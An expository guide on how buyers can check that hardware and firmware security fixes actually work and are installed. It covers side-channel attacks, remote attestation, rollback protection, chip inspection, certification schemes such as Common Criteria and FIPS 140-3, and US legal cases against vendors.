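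The researchers told STMicroelectronics about the flaw in May 2019 and shared their tools. The company sent them a corrected version, and on 12 September they confirmed that it resisted their attacks. STMicroelectronics' *Information on ECDSA signature generation* says that the firmware updates passed evaluation with help from the researchers, a testing laboratory and the French certification body. The evidence is fairly strong, because the testers had already broken the original chip and understood why the attack worked.

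The researchers' method also offers a better test than repeating the whole attack, which would take 400 hours for 300 attempts at 80 minutes each. A tester can load a known key into the chip, collect one batch of signatures, calculate the random number behind each, and check whether signing time still depends on that number's leading zeros. Checking for the cause of the defect in this way can reveal a remaining leak that is too small for the current attack to exploit.

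The two tests can give different results. Moghimi and colleagues found that signing times also varied on a chip from Infineon, another maker, but could not connect the variation to the secret number. The chip passed in the sense that their attack failed, but the variation still gives a future attacker something to investigate, which constant signing times would not.

The researchers said only that the corrected STMicroelectronics chip resisted their own attacks, and they published no timings for it. In the legal notice of *SA0080* (2026), an advisory about a later vulnerability, the company also says that no certification can guarantee resistance to "advanced attacks that have not been tested".

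### Who may test, and on which unit

Anyone can buy a processor and run programs on it, which is partly why university researchers have found so many flaws in processor fixes. Other equipment is harder to obtain, and its licence may forbid security testing or the publication of results. Intel tried a similar restriction in August 2018, when it released microcode with security fixes under a licence that banned users from publishing speed comparisons. It withdrew the condition after complaints. Large buyers should negotiate the right to test, to hire outside testers and to share the results with other customers. They should also keep an unpatched unit, because they will need it for the first step and the vendor may block a return to old firmware.

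Researchers also face legal risk. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop a vendor from suing, and it doesn't apply in other countries. Researchers have better protection if the vendor promises in writing not to take legal action against those who follow agreed rules.

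Vendors usually ask researchers to accept an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date. This gives customers time to install the repair before attackers learn about the flaw, but it can also leave them trusting a repair that has already failed. The day before its May 2019 announcement, Intel asked VUSec to say nothing until November about the problems the announcement did not cover. VUSec agreed and withheld its test suite. For six months, customers who had installed the May updates had no public warning that researchers had already bypassed those updates.

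An embargo can also make published test results misleading. *ZombieLoad*, a study of MDS attacks published in May 2019, reports that two variants failed on a Cascade Lake processor. Cyberus Technology's *TSX Asynchronous Abort* later revealed that the discoverers had found TAA along with those two variants, but the embargo prevented them from publishing it. The published result was accurate, but a reader would have thought Cascade Lake was safer than it was.

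The choice of test unit also affects the result. The vendor supplied both the corrected STMicroelectronics chip and the microcode that ETH Zurich tested. Getting the unit from the vendor lets testers find mistakes before release and ensures that they have the intended version, but it also lets the vendor choose what is tested. Even an honest company may send a carefully prepared engineering sample that differs from its factory's normal output, and a dishonest one may send a specially repaired unit.

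Testers who buy a unit anonymously from an ordinary dealer get what other customers get, but they have to wait for the release, and the dealer may still be selling old stock. One unit is also weak evidence about the rest. Even if a buyer picks five boards at random and all five pass, up to 45% of boards could still be faulty, according to the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence. If the vendor picks the boards, the formula doesn't apply because the sample isn't random.

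A buyer who doubts only the vendor's competence can reasonably start by testing a unit supplied by the vendor, then repeat the tests on one purchased after release. If the buyer doubts the vendor's honesty, they should rely on the purchased unit. For microcode, testers may not need new hardware. VUSec used files Intel had put online, and Moghimi took his from a public collection of old and new versions, which also gave him the vulnerable versions he needed for comparison.

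## Checking that the fix is in the equipment in use

A fix protects only the devices that run it, even if it has passed every outside test. The vendor decides when to release a fix, but customers usually have to install it, and some fixes require an engineer to visit every device. A buyer therefore has to check separately that the fix is installed on its own equipment.

### Replacing boards across Britain

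Installing a fix can take a long time even when everyone agrees that it is necessary, as happened with Huawei's equipment in Britain. Many of the circuit boards ran an old version of another company's real-time operating system, and mainstream support for that version was due to end in 2020. In 2018 the oversight board and the operators told Huawei that they could not accept relying on it long term. The remedy was to replace each circuit board or move it to an operating system that Huawei maintained itself.

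The HCSEC Oversight Board reported the situation at the start of 2021 as shares of the boards originally affected. It said the original number was very large but did not publish it.

| Status | Share of affected boards |
|---|---|
| Updated or replaced by the end of 2019 | 17% |
| Updated or replaced during 2020 | 35% |
| Reached the end of their supported life | 23% |
| Outstanding | 25% |

Huawei and the operators had therefore fixed 52% of the boards, and 25% were still on their list. The other 23% left the list because their support ended. Many of those may have gone out of service, but the Board described the outstanding 25% as boards that were both in use and in support, so the 23% may include some that were still in use and that nobody planned to fix. A customer who hears that a programme is 75% complete should ask what percentage of the equipment has been fixed.

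Work on the networks began 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed Huawei for not acting promptly. Huawei had not matched the support dates of its components to those of its products, and had not noticed the problem on its own. In 2018 it still had no credible plan and no suitable system to move the boards to. It also tended to combine the operating system and the application into one piece of software, which makes them harder to update separately.

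Once the work started, distance slowed it because the boards were spread across the country and engineers often needed physical access to them. The Board called the progress in 2020 remarkable for a year of pandemic restrictions.

Updating a board did not guarantee its long-term security. In 2019 the NCSC examined Huawei's plans for maintaining the replacement operating system and found them unsustainable in practice. By 2021 the Oversight Board thought that a newly discovered flaw in the old system would do considerably less damage than it would have two years earlier, but that a national-scale risk remained. It expected further work that year to make the risk manageable.

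### How a device reports its version

Operators can count updated boards from their maintenance records, but records contain mistakes. They can also query each device for its version number. An uncompromised device will normally report the correct number, but an attacker who controls the firmware can make it report any number.

Remote attestation is a signed report by a device of which firmware and configuration it is running. It is better evidence than a displayed number because the firmware cannot freely choose what the report contains. Designs vary, but the usual sequence is:

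1. Measure the firmware at start-up. A small program built permanently into the chip runs first. It calculates a hash of the next piece of firmware before letting it run, and that piece does the same for the one after it. The chip combines each new hash with the previous result and hashes the two together. Later software can add to the result but cannot set it back to a chosen value.
2. Protect a signing key. The chip holds a secret key that ordinary firmware cannot read. The chip's maker issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
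3. Sign a report. The verifier, the computer that checks the device, sends it a new random number. The chip signs the measurements together with that number, so an attacker cannot reuse a report from last month.
4. Compare the report with reference values. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurements with the vendor's published values for genuine firmware.
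5. Apply a minimum version. The verifier rejects genuine firmware that is older than the first version with the fix.

Suppose the maker of the invented BMC gives its faulty firmware security version number 6 and its corrected firmware 7, and the buyer sets the minimum at 7. A server that missed the update sends a genuine report containing a 6, and the verifier rejects it. If an attacker alters the old firmware to report version 7, the verifier rejects that too, because the chip measured the altered firmware before it ran and its hash matches no reference value.

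### Intel's renewal of keys after a flaw

Intel uses attestation in TDX, the feature that protects a customer's data from the company running the server, and in an older feature called SGX. Both create a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside the processor. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that such an environment can produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted.

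An attacker who used a security flaw in the processor to steal the signing key could still sign false reports after the owner installs the fix. Intel therefore makes the key depend on both a secret in the processor and the security version of the software that protects it. When the owner installs the fixed version, the processor calculates a new key that the old version could not have calculated, and Intel issues a certificate for it. Intel also publishes new signed reference values. A verifier that uses them will classify a machine with the fix as "UpToDate" and one without it as "OutOfDate".

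However, many verifiers don't get the new values straight away. Under Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a verifier that asks for early values gets them on the day Intel discloses the flaw, while one that asks for standard values, or doesn't specify, gets them 12 months later. For the flaws that Intel disclosed on 10 February 2026, which affect only TDX, the standard values arrive on 10 February 2027. Until then, a verifier with default settings can classify a machine as up to date even though it lacks the February 2026 fixes. The delay presumably gives operators time to update without locking their customers out, but anyone using attestation to check a recent fix needs the early values.

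A verifier may also make the opposite error and reject a machine whose owner has started the repair but not completed the last step. Some of Intel's microcode fixes count in attestation only after the owner installs a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor. The owner has to get the new BIOS from the server's maker. Other fixes need a full restart.

Intel's checking software has also had a fault, which meant that a verifier's report could omit some of the security advisories that applied to the machine, although the overall status was correct. Intel released a correction in late 2025. According to the guidance, Intel also may not have assessed processors past the end of their servicing life. As with the British boards, the oldest equipment can therefore drop out of the count even though it is no safer.

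### What the report does and does not prove

A valid report is good evidence that a chip with a genuine key started a particular version of the firmware. The buyer still needs other evidence that the installed fix works, because neither the report nor a patch presence test is evidence that the version is sound.

The measurements usually describe the firmware at start-up, so they may not change if an attacker breaks into a running device through some other flaw. The chip also may not measure everything. If it measures only the bootloader, the one part that the root of trust on Supermicro's newer board checked, the report will look normal even if an attacker has altered the kernel.

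The verifier still relies on the vendor, which issues the certificates for the keys and publishes the reference values. A careless vendor might publish the wrong values, and a dishonest one could certify a key that isn't in a genuine chip or publish a reference value for firmware with a backdoor. If an independent reviewer has rebuilt the firmware from source, the buyer can use the reviewer's hash as the reference value instead of the vendor's. The buyer can't replace the key certificates in a similar way, because only the maker knows which keys it put into its chips.

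### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat attestation cheaply. The researchers placed a small device between the server's memory and its motherboard, and exploited weaknesses in how the processors encrypt data in memory.

SecurityWeek reports that BadRAM, an attack disclosed in late 2024, broke AMD's protection with $10 of equipment. Its successor, Battering RAM, worked against both Intel and AMD. The device cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team worked. A third attack, WireTap, became public in September 2025. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, it costs under $1,000 and takes under 45 minutes. The attackers obtained a signing key and used it to forge reports that Intel's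 own verification software accepted.

These attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. In October 2025, several of the WireTap researchers announced TEE.fail, which extended the method to the current type. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes a setup built from second-hand equipment for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such attacks at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system.

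Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from Intel machines that had every available fix and the status "UpToDate". With such a key, they could sign false reports about any machine, even one with no protection. The method also helped them pass checks on Nvidia products. Intel told them that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption in current processors. A machine with this status therefore has the fixes Intel requires but may still have known weaknesses.

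Intel and AMD replied that their protections do not cover physical attacks. Intel's short announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), states that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Both companies had set this limit before the attacks, so it would be unfair to accuse either of breaking a promise.

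Whether the limit matters depends on who holds the machine. A company checking servers in its own guarded building has little reason to fear that its staff will attach devices to the memory. But people often want attestation because someone they don't trust holds the machine. Chuang and colleagues found the largest gap in blockchain networks, some of which let anyone join with a computer that passes attestation. The person running that computer has unlimited physical access to it and a financial motive to cheat. A government that relied on attestation to monitor an uncooperative company would have much the same problem.

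According to Chuang and colleagues, some of these networks have since begun to check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only processors on a list. Both measures again require trust in whoever guards the data centre.

### Keeping the old version out

A buyer who has confirmed that a fix is installed also needs to know that it will stay installed. Rollback, which means reinstalling an older, vulnerable version, would remove the fix. The old version still has the vendor's genuine signature, so if a BMC accepts any correctly signed firmware, an attacker with administrator rights can reinstall the old version and use the flaw that the new one repaired.

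Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number where firmware cannot lower it. Some chips record it in fuses, which they can blow but never restore. When the invented BMC first runs version 7, it raises its stored minimum from 6 to 7, and its start-up program then refuses to run version 6 despite the valid signature. The vendor has to raise the number with every security fix, because the chip allows rollback between releases with the same number.

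Some vendors leave out rollback protection or let customers switch it off, and they can have good reasons. If an update makes a server crash, its owner will want the old version back. A vendor can reduce this problem by letting customers run the new release for a few weeks before they raise the minimum version the device accepts, but the device remains open to rollback during that time.

The layout rules in Supermicro's last fix block an old release only if it happens to break them, so they are less reliable than a version check.

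If a device has no rollback protection, attestation can reveal a rollback afterwards, provided the verifier enforces a minimum version and repeats the check. An annual check leaves an attacker a year to install the old version, use it and put the new one back. Microcode needs particular care because a processor loses its update when the power goes off. The BIOS or operating system has to reload the update at every start, so a technician who restores an old disk or BIOS can accidentally undo the fix.

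A buyer can test rollback protection by trying to install the old release on a spare patched unit. The test should cover every way an administrator could install it, including through recovery mode, because the vendor may have added the version check to only one of them.

### Checking a sample of a fleet

When devices support attestation, a buyer can check all of them automatically. With older equipment, somebody may have to visit each device or read the firmware from a memory chip, in which case a buyer with thousands of devices can realistically check only a sample.

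The formula for tests without a failure, used earlier for repeated attacks, also applies to sampling machines. If a buyer picks 59 machines at random and finds the fix on all of them, the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the fleet is unpatched, since 0.95^59 is about 4.8%. At the same confidence, lowering that limit to 2% takes 149 machines, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

These numbers hold for a fleet of any size, though a small fleet needs slightly fewer. The buyer with 400 servers would need to check only 55. But even after a clean sample of 59, up to 19 servers could still be unpatched. To have a 95% chance of finding a single unpatched server among 400, the buyer would have to check 380 of them. Sampling is a sensible way to find out whether an update programme has broadly worked, but a poor way to protect a network in which one vulnerable machine is enough to let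 an attacker in.

If one of the 59 machines turns out to be unpatched, the upper bound rises from 5% to about 8%. The reason it was unpatched matters more than the new figure. A server that was switched off on the day of the update may be the only one missed, but if the server's model never received the fix, there are probably others like it.

The buyer must also draw the sample at random from a complete list of the equipment, because machines missing from the list are probably the ones that engineers forgot to update. Nobody who installed the fix should choose the machines. Unpatched machines also tend to come in groups. If 12 of the 400 servers use an older board with no corrected firmware, a random sample of 59 has about a 14% chance of including none of them. The buyer should therefore check some machines of every model and at every site.

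### Fixes made in silicon

Microcode cannot correct some defects in a chip's circuits, or can correct them only by slowing the chip down. The maker then changes the circuit and manufactures a new revision. Nobody can install such a fix on an existing chip, so the buyer has to find out which revision is in each machine.

Intel calls a processor revision a stepping. Software can read an identifying number from the processor, and its last digit gives the stepping. A processor numbered 906EB has stepping B, and 906ED is a later revision of the same model. *Platform Security Guidance* lists affected processors partly by these numbers. However, Intel uses the label "Not Affected" both for processors that never had a flaw and for those with a correction in hardware, so a buyer can't always tell from the table which applies. Moghimi's test of Ice Lake chips is also a reason to be cautious about the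 label.

A stepping number is also only the maker's statement about the circuit, so an examiner has to look at the circuit itself to check it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well such an inspection detects small changes. They were looking for malicious alterations that a factory might make, but a fix can be just as small.

A digital chip consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do a simple logical job. The researchers had four chips from successive manufacturing generations, with the smallest features ranging from 90 down to 28 nanometres (billionths of a metre). They could not alter finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. Each chip then differed from its files in ten places, and his colleagues had to find the differences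 without knowing where they were.

The researchers milled and etched away the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, then took thousands of pictures of it with an electron microscope. Software aligned the pictures with the design files, cut out the image of each cell, and compared it with images of other cells with the same label.

| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found, out of 10 | False alarms | Imaging time |
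|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, and in each case the altered design specified a different cell from the one on the chip. The software also raised 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 cells, which is few enough for an analyst to check the pictures by hand. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and at 28 nanometres a single hair can hide a whole row.

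The method needs the design files because a picture shows only which cell is present, not which one should be there. Chip makers guard these files at least as closely as source code. Without them, a buyer could compare pictures of the old and new revisions, but would then have to work out what every difference does. Even with the files, which come from the maker, a match is evidence that the factory followed the design, and the buyer still has to establish that the design contains a working fix.

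The examination destroys the chip, so results from a sample can only support an inference about the chips in use. For 28-nanometre chips, the rule of 59 would require destroying 59 chips and running a microscope continuously for about 88 days. Methods that leave the chip intact are not yet a practical alternative. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) notes that X-ray imaging at sufficient detail has so far required a particle accelerator, and that infrared imaging shows less detail.

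Puschner and colleagues expected better microscopes and software to improve detection. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures and found that these would solve only part of the problem. Their software caught all 40 of the original changes, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But it could not tell apart five pairs of cells on the 28-nanometre chip that do different jobs but have identical patterns of visible connections. Most of the look-alike pairs across the four chips were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it.

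Reversing one signal in a chip can make a security check useless. Dorschel and colleagues showed this in a simulation of a small processor, where exchanging two cells in the design made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the altered chip.

Their finding applies to this kind of image. A more sensitive technique might distinguish some of the pairs, but using it across a whole chip would be expensive. Current server processors have features much smaller than 28 nanometres, so they are likely to be harder to inspect than any chip in the study. Dorschel and colleagues suggest that designers identify the look-alike cells in advance and avoid them in products that need high assurance. They expect this to increase chip area and reduce speed only slightly.

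## Certificates, laboratory reports and signed statements

Most buyers rely on a laboratory hired by the vendor, or on the vendor's own signed statement, rather than photographing the inside of a chip or comparing two versions of its firmware themselves. A laboratory's opinion can be useful because laboratories often read source code and designs that customers never see. But a laboratory examines a product as it stands on one date, and every later security fix changes it.

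Several schemes organise this work. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as chips, smart cards and firewalls, and EUCC is the European Union's scheme for applying it. FIPS 140-3 is an American standard, also used in Canada, for cryptographic modules, which are the parts of a product that encrypt data and hold secret keys. The mobile industry association GSMA runs NESAS, which covers telephone network equipment. S.A.F.E. covers firmware and belongs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware.

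| Scheme | What the examiner sees | What the public sees | After a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Product and design documents, with source code at higher levels | Certificate, summary report and the vendor's list of security claims | The certificate still covers only the old version |
| EUCC | The same | The same | The vendor can use a patching procedure that the laboratory has checked |
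| FIPS 140-3 | Module, design documents and source code | Certificate and a description of the module | The laboratory retests what the patch affects |
| NESAS | The vendor's processes and the working product | Summary of the process audit | The earlier tests don't cover the new release |
| S.A.F.E. | Firmware source code | Short signed report with a hash of the firmware | The reviewer can examine the changes and report again |

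In all of these arrangements, the vendor pays the examiner and can hire a different one next time. Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3, a separate body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work before a certificate is issued, which limits how lenient the laboratory can be.

### What Common Criteria asks about flaws

A vendor that wants a Common Criteria certificate lists its product's security claims, and the laboratory evaluates the product against that list. The vendor can add a commitment about handling flaws that come to light later. The standard calls this requirement ALC_FLR, for flaw remediation. NIAP's *Assurance Package for Flaw Remediation* (2024), from the body that runs the American scheme, sets out its three levels:

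- Level 1: the vendor has written procedures for tracking every reported flaw in each release, describing its nature and effect, identifying a corrective action and informing users.
- Level 2: the vendor also has a way to receive reports from users, a procedure to ensure that it remedies reported flaws, and safeguards against corrections that introduce new ones.
- Level 3: the vendor also responds in good time, sends reports and corrections automatically to registered users, and names a contact for security questions.

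At every level, the evaluator checks whether the vendor's documents meet these requirements. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2002) acknowledges that the requirements "contain no provision to verify" that the vendor follows its procedures, although evaluators can use other parts of an evaluation to help check this. The current method, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), also focuses on the documents. To assess the safeguards against new flaws, for example, the evaluator checks whether the procedures explain how the vendor decides what mix of analysis and testing a correction needs, but does not test a correction.

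This is partly unavoidable, since the evaluation ends before the flaws appear. But the standard for the documents isn't high. Under the 2002 method, a vendor can post a correction on its website for one month and then take it down, provided users know when to look. It can also count a change to the user instructions as a permanent correction, leaving the code unchanged, if it judges that to be the best solution.

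A vendor could therefore meet all three levels of ALC_FLR and still issue two fixes that fail, as Supermicro did. ALC_FLR is evidence that a vendor has a way to receive bug reports and a plan for handling them. Some vendors lack even that, so the requirement helps rule out the worst of them.

No standard assurance level of Common Criteria includes ALC_FLR, so a buyer has to check whether the vendor claimed it. Nearly half of all published lists of security claims include it, and the number of ALC_FLR claims rose by about 80% between 2021 and 2025, according to ICCC's *The Rise of Flaw Remediation* (2026), the summary of a talk at the annual Common Criteria conference.

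### When a certified product needs a patch

Correcting a flaw changes the product, so according to the 2002 method, the corrected product is no longer the certified version. The vendor can ask for the certificate to cover the new version too. If the change is minor, the certification body may accept the vendor's written analysis of its effects. If it is major, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again. Until the certificate covers the new version, a customer who requires the certified version will get the one with the flaw.

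EUCC, which began to apply in February 2025, deals with this problem more directly. A vendor can submit its patching procedure for certification along with the product, and the laboratory checks that the update mechanism works as the vendor describes. What happens to a later patch depends on what it changes:

- If it changes only functions outside the part that the laboratory evaluated, the vendor reports it within five working days and the certificate stands.
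- If it makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the vendor sends it to the laboratory within five working days, and the certification body can then update the certificate.
- If it corrects a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the vendor sends it for re-evaluation within five working days, but may release it to customers in the meantime.

It is sensible to let the vendor release a critical patch before the laboratory finishes its re-evaluation, because attackers could exploit the defect in the meantime. But customers then install the most important patches with only the vendor's assurance that they work. A buyer should ask whether the laboratory has finished its re-evaluation, and check the certificate again a few months later.

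A FIPS 140-3 certificate also covers only the module versions listed on it, so even a one-line fix creates an uncertified version. A vendor fixing a publicly listed vulnerability can use a shorter revalidation process, in which the laboratory tests only the requirements the fix affects. The government programme must then review the laboratory's submission, and its queue for new modules has at times been longer than a year.

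American federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information, so an agency that installs a fix before the new certificate is issued may break the rule. Waiting for the certificate means running a module with a publicly known flaw. The patched module is nearly always more secure. A vendor's statement that its product is "FIPS validated" may refer to an old version that careful customers no longer run.

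### Network equipment

NESAS combines an audit of the vendor with tests of a product. Auditors visit the vendor and examine how it develops and maintains equipment, including how it reviews source code, tracks changes and repairs vulnerabilities. An accredited laboratory then tests one release of the product against specifications from 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks. The laboratory also examines records meant to show that the vendor followed its audited processes when it built that product. This check, which has no equivalent in ALC_FLR, provides some evidence of whether the vendor has changed its practice.

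The laboratory tests products mostly from the outside. It checks, for instance, that the equipment enforces passwords, closes unused network ports and keeps working when it receives malformed messages, but it does not read the source code line by line. In 2020 Huawei announced that its 4G and 5G base stations had passed NESAS. The same year, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei had made only limited progress on its software engineering. Both can be true, because equipment with an unsafe copying function may still keep working through every malformed message the laboratory sends.

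### Signed reviews of firmware

Large data-centre operators wanted something closer to a code review without each having to commission one. In the resulting programme, OCP S.A.F.E., the vendor chooses a reviewer from an approved list, and the reviewer reads the firmware's source code. The Open Compute Project's *About OCP S.A.F.E* lists people from Google and Microsoft as the programme's leads.

NCC Group, one of the reviewing companies, describes the OCP S.A.F.E. review process in its guide *OCP S.A.F.E. How To*. The review starts from a threat model, which describes who might attack the device and how. At the end, the vendor receives a detailed confidential report, and the reviewer signs a short one for publication. The short report gives the hash of the firmware, so a customer can calculate the hash of an update and check whether it is the reviewed firmware. If the device supports remote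 attestation, the customer can also compare the published hash with the one the device reports. The guide also describes follow-up reviews, in which the reviewer can examine a later patch without starting again.

This suits claims that a defect has been fixed better than the older schemes, because a buyer can ask for a review of the specific change and get a signed result for a specific binary. The buyer should still ask whether the reviewer compiled the firmware or took the hash from the vendor.

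Microsoft writes that a reviewer in the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme provides a signed attestation to the quality of the component. NCC Group, one of the reviewers, says the programme gives only an assurance that somebody performed a review with a common approach. NCC Group's description is safer to rely on. *OCP S.A.F.E. Security Evaluation*, from Keysight, another reviewer, explains that nobody passes or fails and that every evaluation is expected to produce findings. Yet the Open Compute Project designates a device "approved" and issues it a logo once the reviewer submits the report, so a customer who sees only the logo could easily think the device had passed a test.

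A short report with no findings is also ambiguous. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* advises vendors to arrange a review before the firmware is finished, so that they can fix problems and publish "a minimal, clean short form report". Customers benefit from the fixes, but they can't tell from a clean report whether the reviewer found nothing or found 20 flaws that the vendor then corrected. The second case would be a reason to look harder at the vendor's other products.

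The full reports are more informative, and vendors sometimes publish them. Microsoft hired NCC Group to examine Caliptra, a root-of-trust design for data-centre chips, in August and September 2023. The public report (NCC Group, 2023) describes individual findings over many pages.

Buyers should also check what a review covered. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) notes that American agencies can now decide for themselves whether to ask vendors for a list of a product's software components. A buyer with such a list can see whether the review covered other suppliers' code as well as the vendor's own. Resistance to physical attack is a separate scope, for which IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends reviewing the chip's design code as well as measuring and disturbing the working chip.

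### A flaw that passed about 80 evaluations

In September 2024 the French security company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in a cryptographic library from Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips. The library's code for producing digital signatures had a timing fault similar to the one in the STMicroelectronics chip in the TPM-FAIL study. An attacker who opened a device that used the library and recorded its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes could work out the secret key and copy the device.

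NinjaLab demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to accounts, and found the same flaw in newer Infineon chips. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years. A reader's comment under Schneier's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) quotes the researchers' estimate that the chips and the faulty part of the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations from 2010 to 2024, and just under 30 certificate maintenances. All were at the two highest levels of testing for resistance to attack.

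The formula for trials without a success puts the chance that any one of those eighty evaluations would find the flaw below 3.7%, at 95% confidence, but only if the evaluations were independent. They almost certainly weren't, because many products used the same library, and a laboratory evaluating a product can reuse the results of an earlier evaluation of its chip. The eighty evaluations may amount to only a few fresh examinations of the faulty step. A buyer should treat a long list of certificates for one component as much weaker evidence than its length suggests.

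A buyer choosing between a certified chip and one that no laboratory has examined should probably choose the certified one. EUCLEAK is well known because evaluators missed it, whereas the flaws they catch are usually removed before the product goes on sale, and nobody publishes a count of them. The certificates also covered only resistance to attackers with a defined level of skill, time and equipment, and EUCLEAK requires physical possession of the device, specialist equipment and rare expertise.

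The defence is weaker at explaining why evaluators missed this flaw. Calculations whose duration depends on a secret are a well-known danger, and evaluators at these levels normally have the source code. NinjaLab did not, and had to work out how the library behaved by using a programmable card with a similar chip.

The repair also shows that a fix can exist without being certified or reaching devices already in use. SC Media reports that NinjaLab began its disclosure on 19 April 2024, and that Infineon confirmed on 26 July that it had implemented and tested a patch. The corrected library apparently had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when NinjaLab went public, so for a time only the vulnerable version had a certificate. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced Infineon's library with its own from firmware version 5.7, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. But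 owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so every older key remains vulnerable.

### The American attestation form

A signed statement costs much less than laboratory testing, and its value depends on what happens to a vendor that signs a false one. In the largest experiment with such statements, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies from 2022 to obtain attestations from their software vendors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains that vendors had to state that they developed their software in line with NIST guidance, and that the government's cybersecurity agency collected the statements in a central repository.

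The standard form, which the White House approved in March 2024, required a signature from the chief executive or someone with authority to bind the company. The signatory stated, among other things, that the company protected its software build environments and checked its products for vulnerabilities. A deliberately false statement could be a crime. The form did not cover individual repairs, so it was at best evidence about the vendor's process.

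On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB as saying that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and had neglected threats from insecure hardware. Agencies can still use the form, but no government-wide rule requires them to. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the administration had already retracted a directive to write the form into federal procurement rules.

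OMB's point about hardware is fair, because a company could sign the form truthfully and still sell a badly designed chip. The complaint about the burden is more doubtful. Lipner wrote *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* for SAFECode, an association of software companies, which might be expected to welcome less paperwork. But SAFECode did not find the form especially burdensome, and its main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's recommended practices. If Lipner is right, good vendors lost little by signing, and the form mainly created a legal risk for bad ones.

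### What happened to vendors accused of false statements

That legal risk exists even without the form. The False Claims Act penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for government money, with damages of up to three times the government's loss. It also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

Cisco paid $8.6 million in 2019 to settle a case about video surveillance software it had sold to federal and state agencies. A security specialist at a Danish partner company had told Cisco in 2008 that the software had flaws that could let an intruder take control of the whole system. The plaintiffs argued that Cisco kept selling the software for years without disclosing the flaws, and that selling it to agencies implied that the software met the government's security standards. They did not rely on a statement that Cisco had fixed the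 flaws. Cisco advised customers in 2013 to move to a newer version. It said nobody had shown that an intruder used the flaws, and it settled without admitting liability.

The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes the government's case against Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA. The government alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company sold agencies machines with vulnerable software, failed to adequately correct the design features that caused the vulnerabilities, and falsely claimed that the software followed international and NIST standards. The case was settled in July 2025 with "no determination of liability", according to the department. SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults* reports that Illumina denied the allegations and said it had settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty.

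Neither case proved that a vendor had lied. The sums are also small for companies of this size: Cisco's payment equalled about an hour and a half of its revenue that year. The Act is useful for checking repairs because its reward gives employees a reason to speak, and they may know that a fix is cosmetic long before any outsider could find out. An insider started each case, and Illumina's former manager received $1.9 million of the settlement. The Act applies only when government money is involved, so an ordinary company can't rely on it.

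### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against a company that deceives its customers about security. In 2015 it accused Oracle of misleading customers by promising that updates would keep its Java software "safe and secure" when the update program removed only the most recent previous version and left older, vulnerable ones on the computer. In 2016 it accused the router maker ASUS of telling customers that their firmware was current when a newer version with security fixes was available. Both companies settled, and ASUS agreed to a security programme with independent assessments every two years for 20 years.

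The case against D-Link, another router maker, went further in court but also ended without a verdict. D-Link had advertised its products as "easy to secure" and as having "advanced network security". The FTC alleged in 2017 that the company had built fixed login details into camera software and had left a secret key for signing software on a public website for about six months. A judge dismissed three of the six counts that year, partly because the FTC had not identified consumers who had suffered actual harm. The parties settled the rest in 2019, before trial. D-Link admitted nothing and paid no fine.

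D-Link accepted conditions relevant to its claims about process, including planning for security, testing products for vulnerabilities before release, accepting reports from researchers and providing automatic firmware updates. An outside assessor must examine this programme every two years for ten years. The FTC can reject the company's choice of assessor. The assessor must identify the evidence behind each conclusion and cannot rely solely on what D-Link's managers say.

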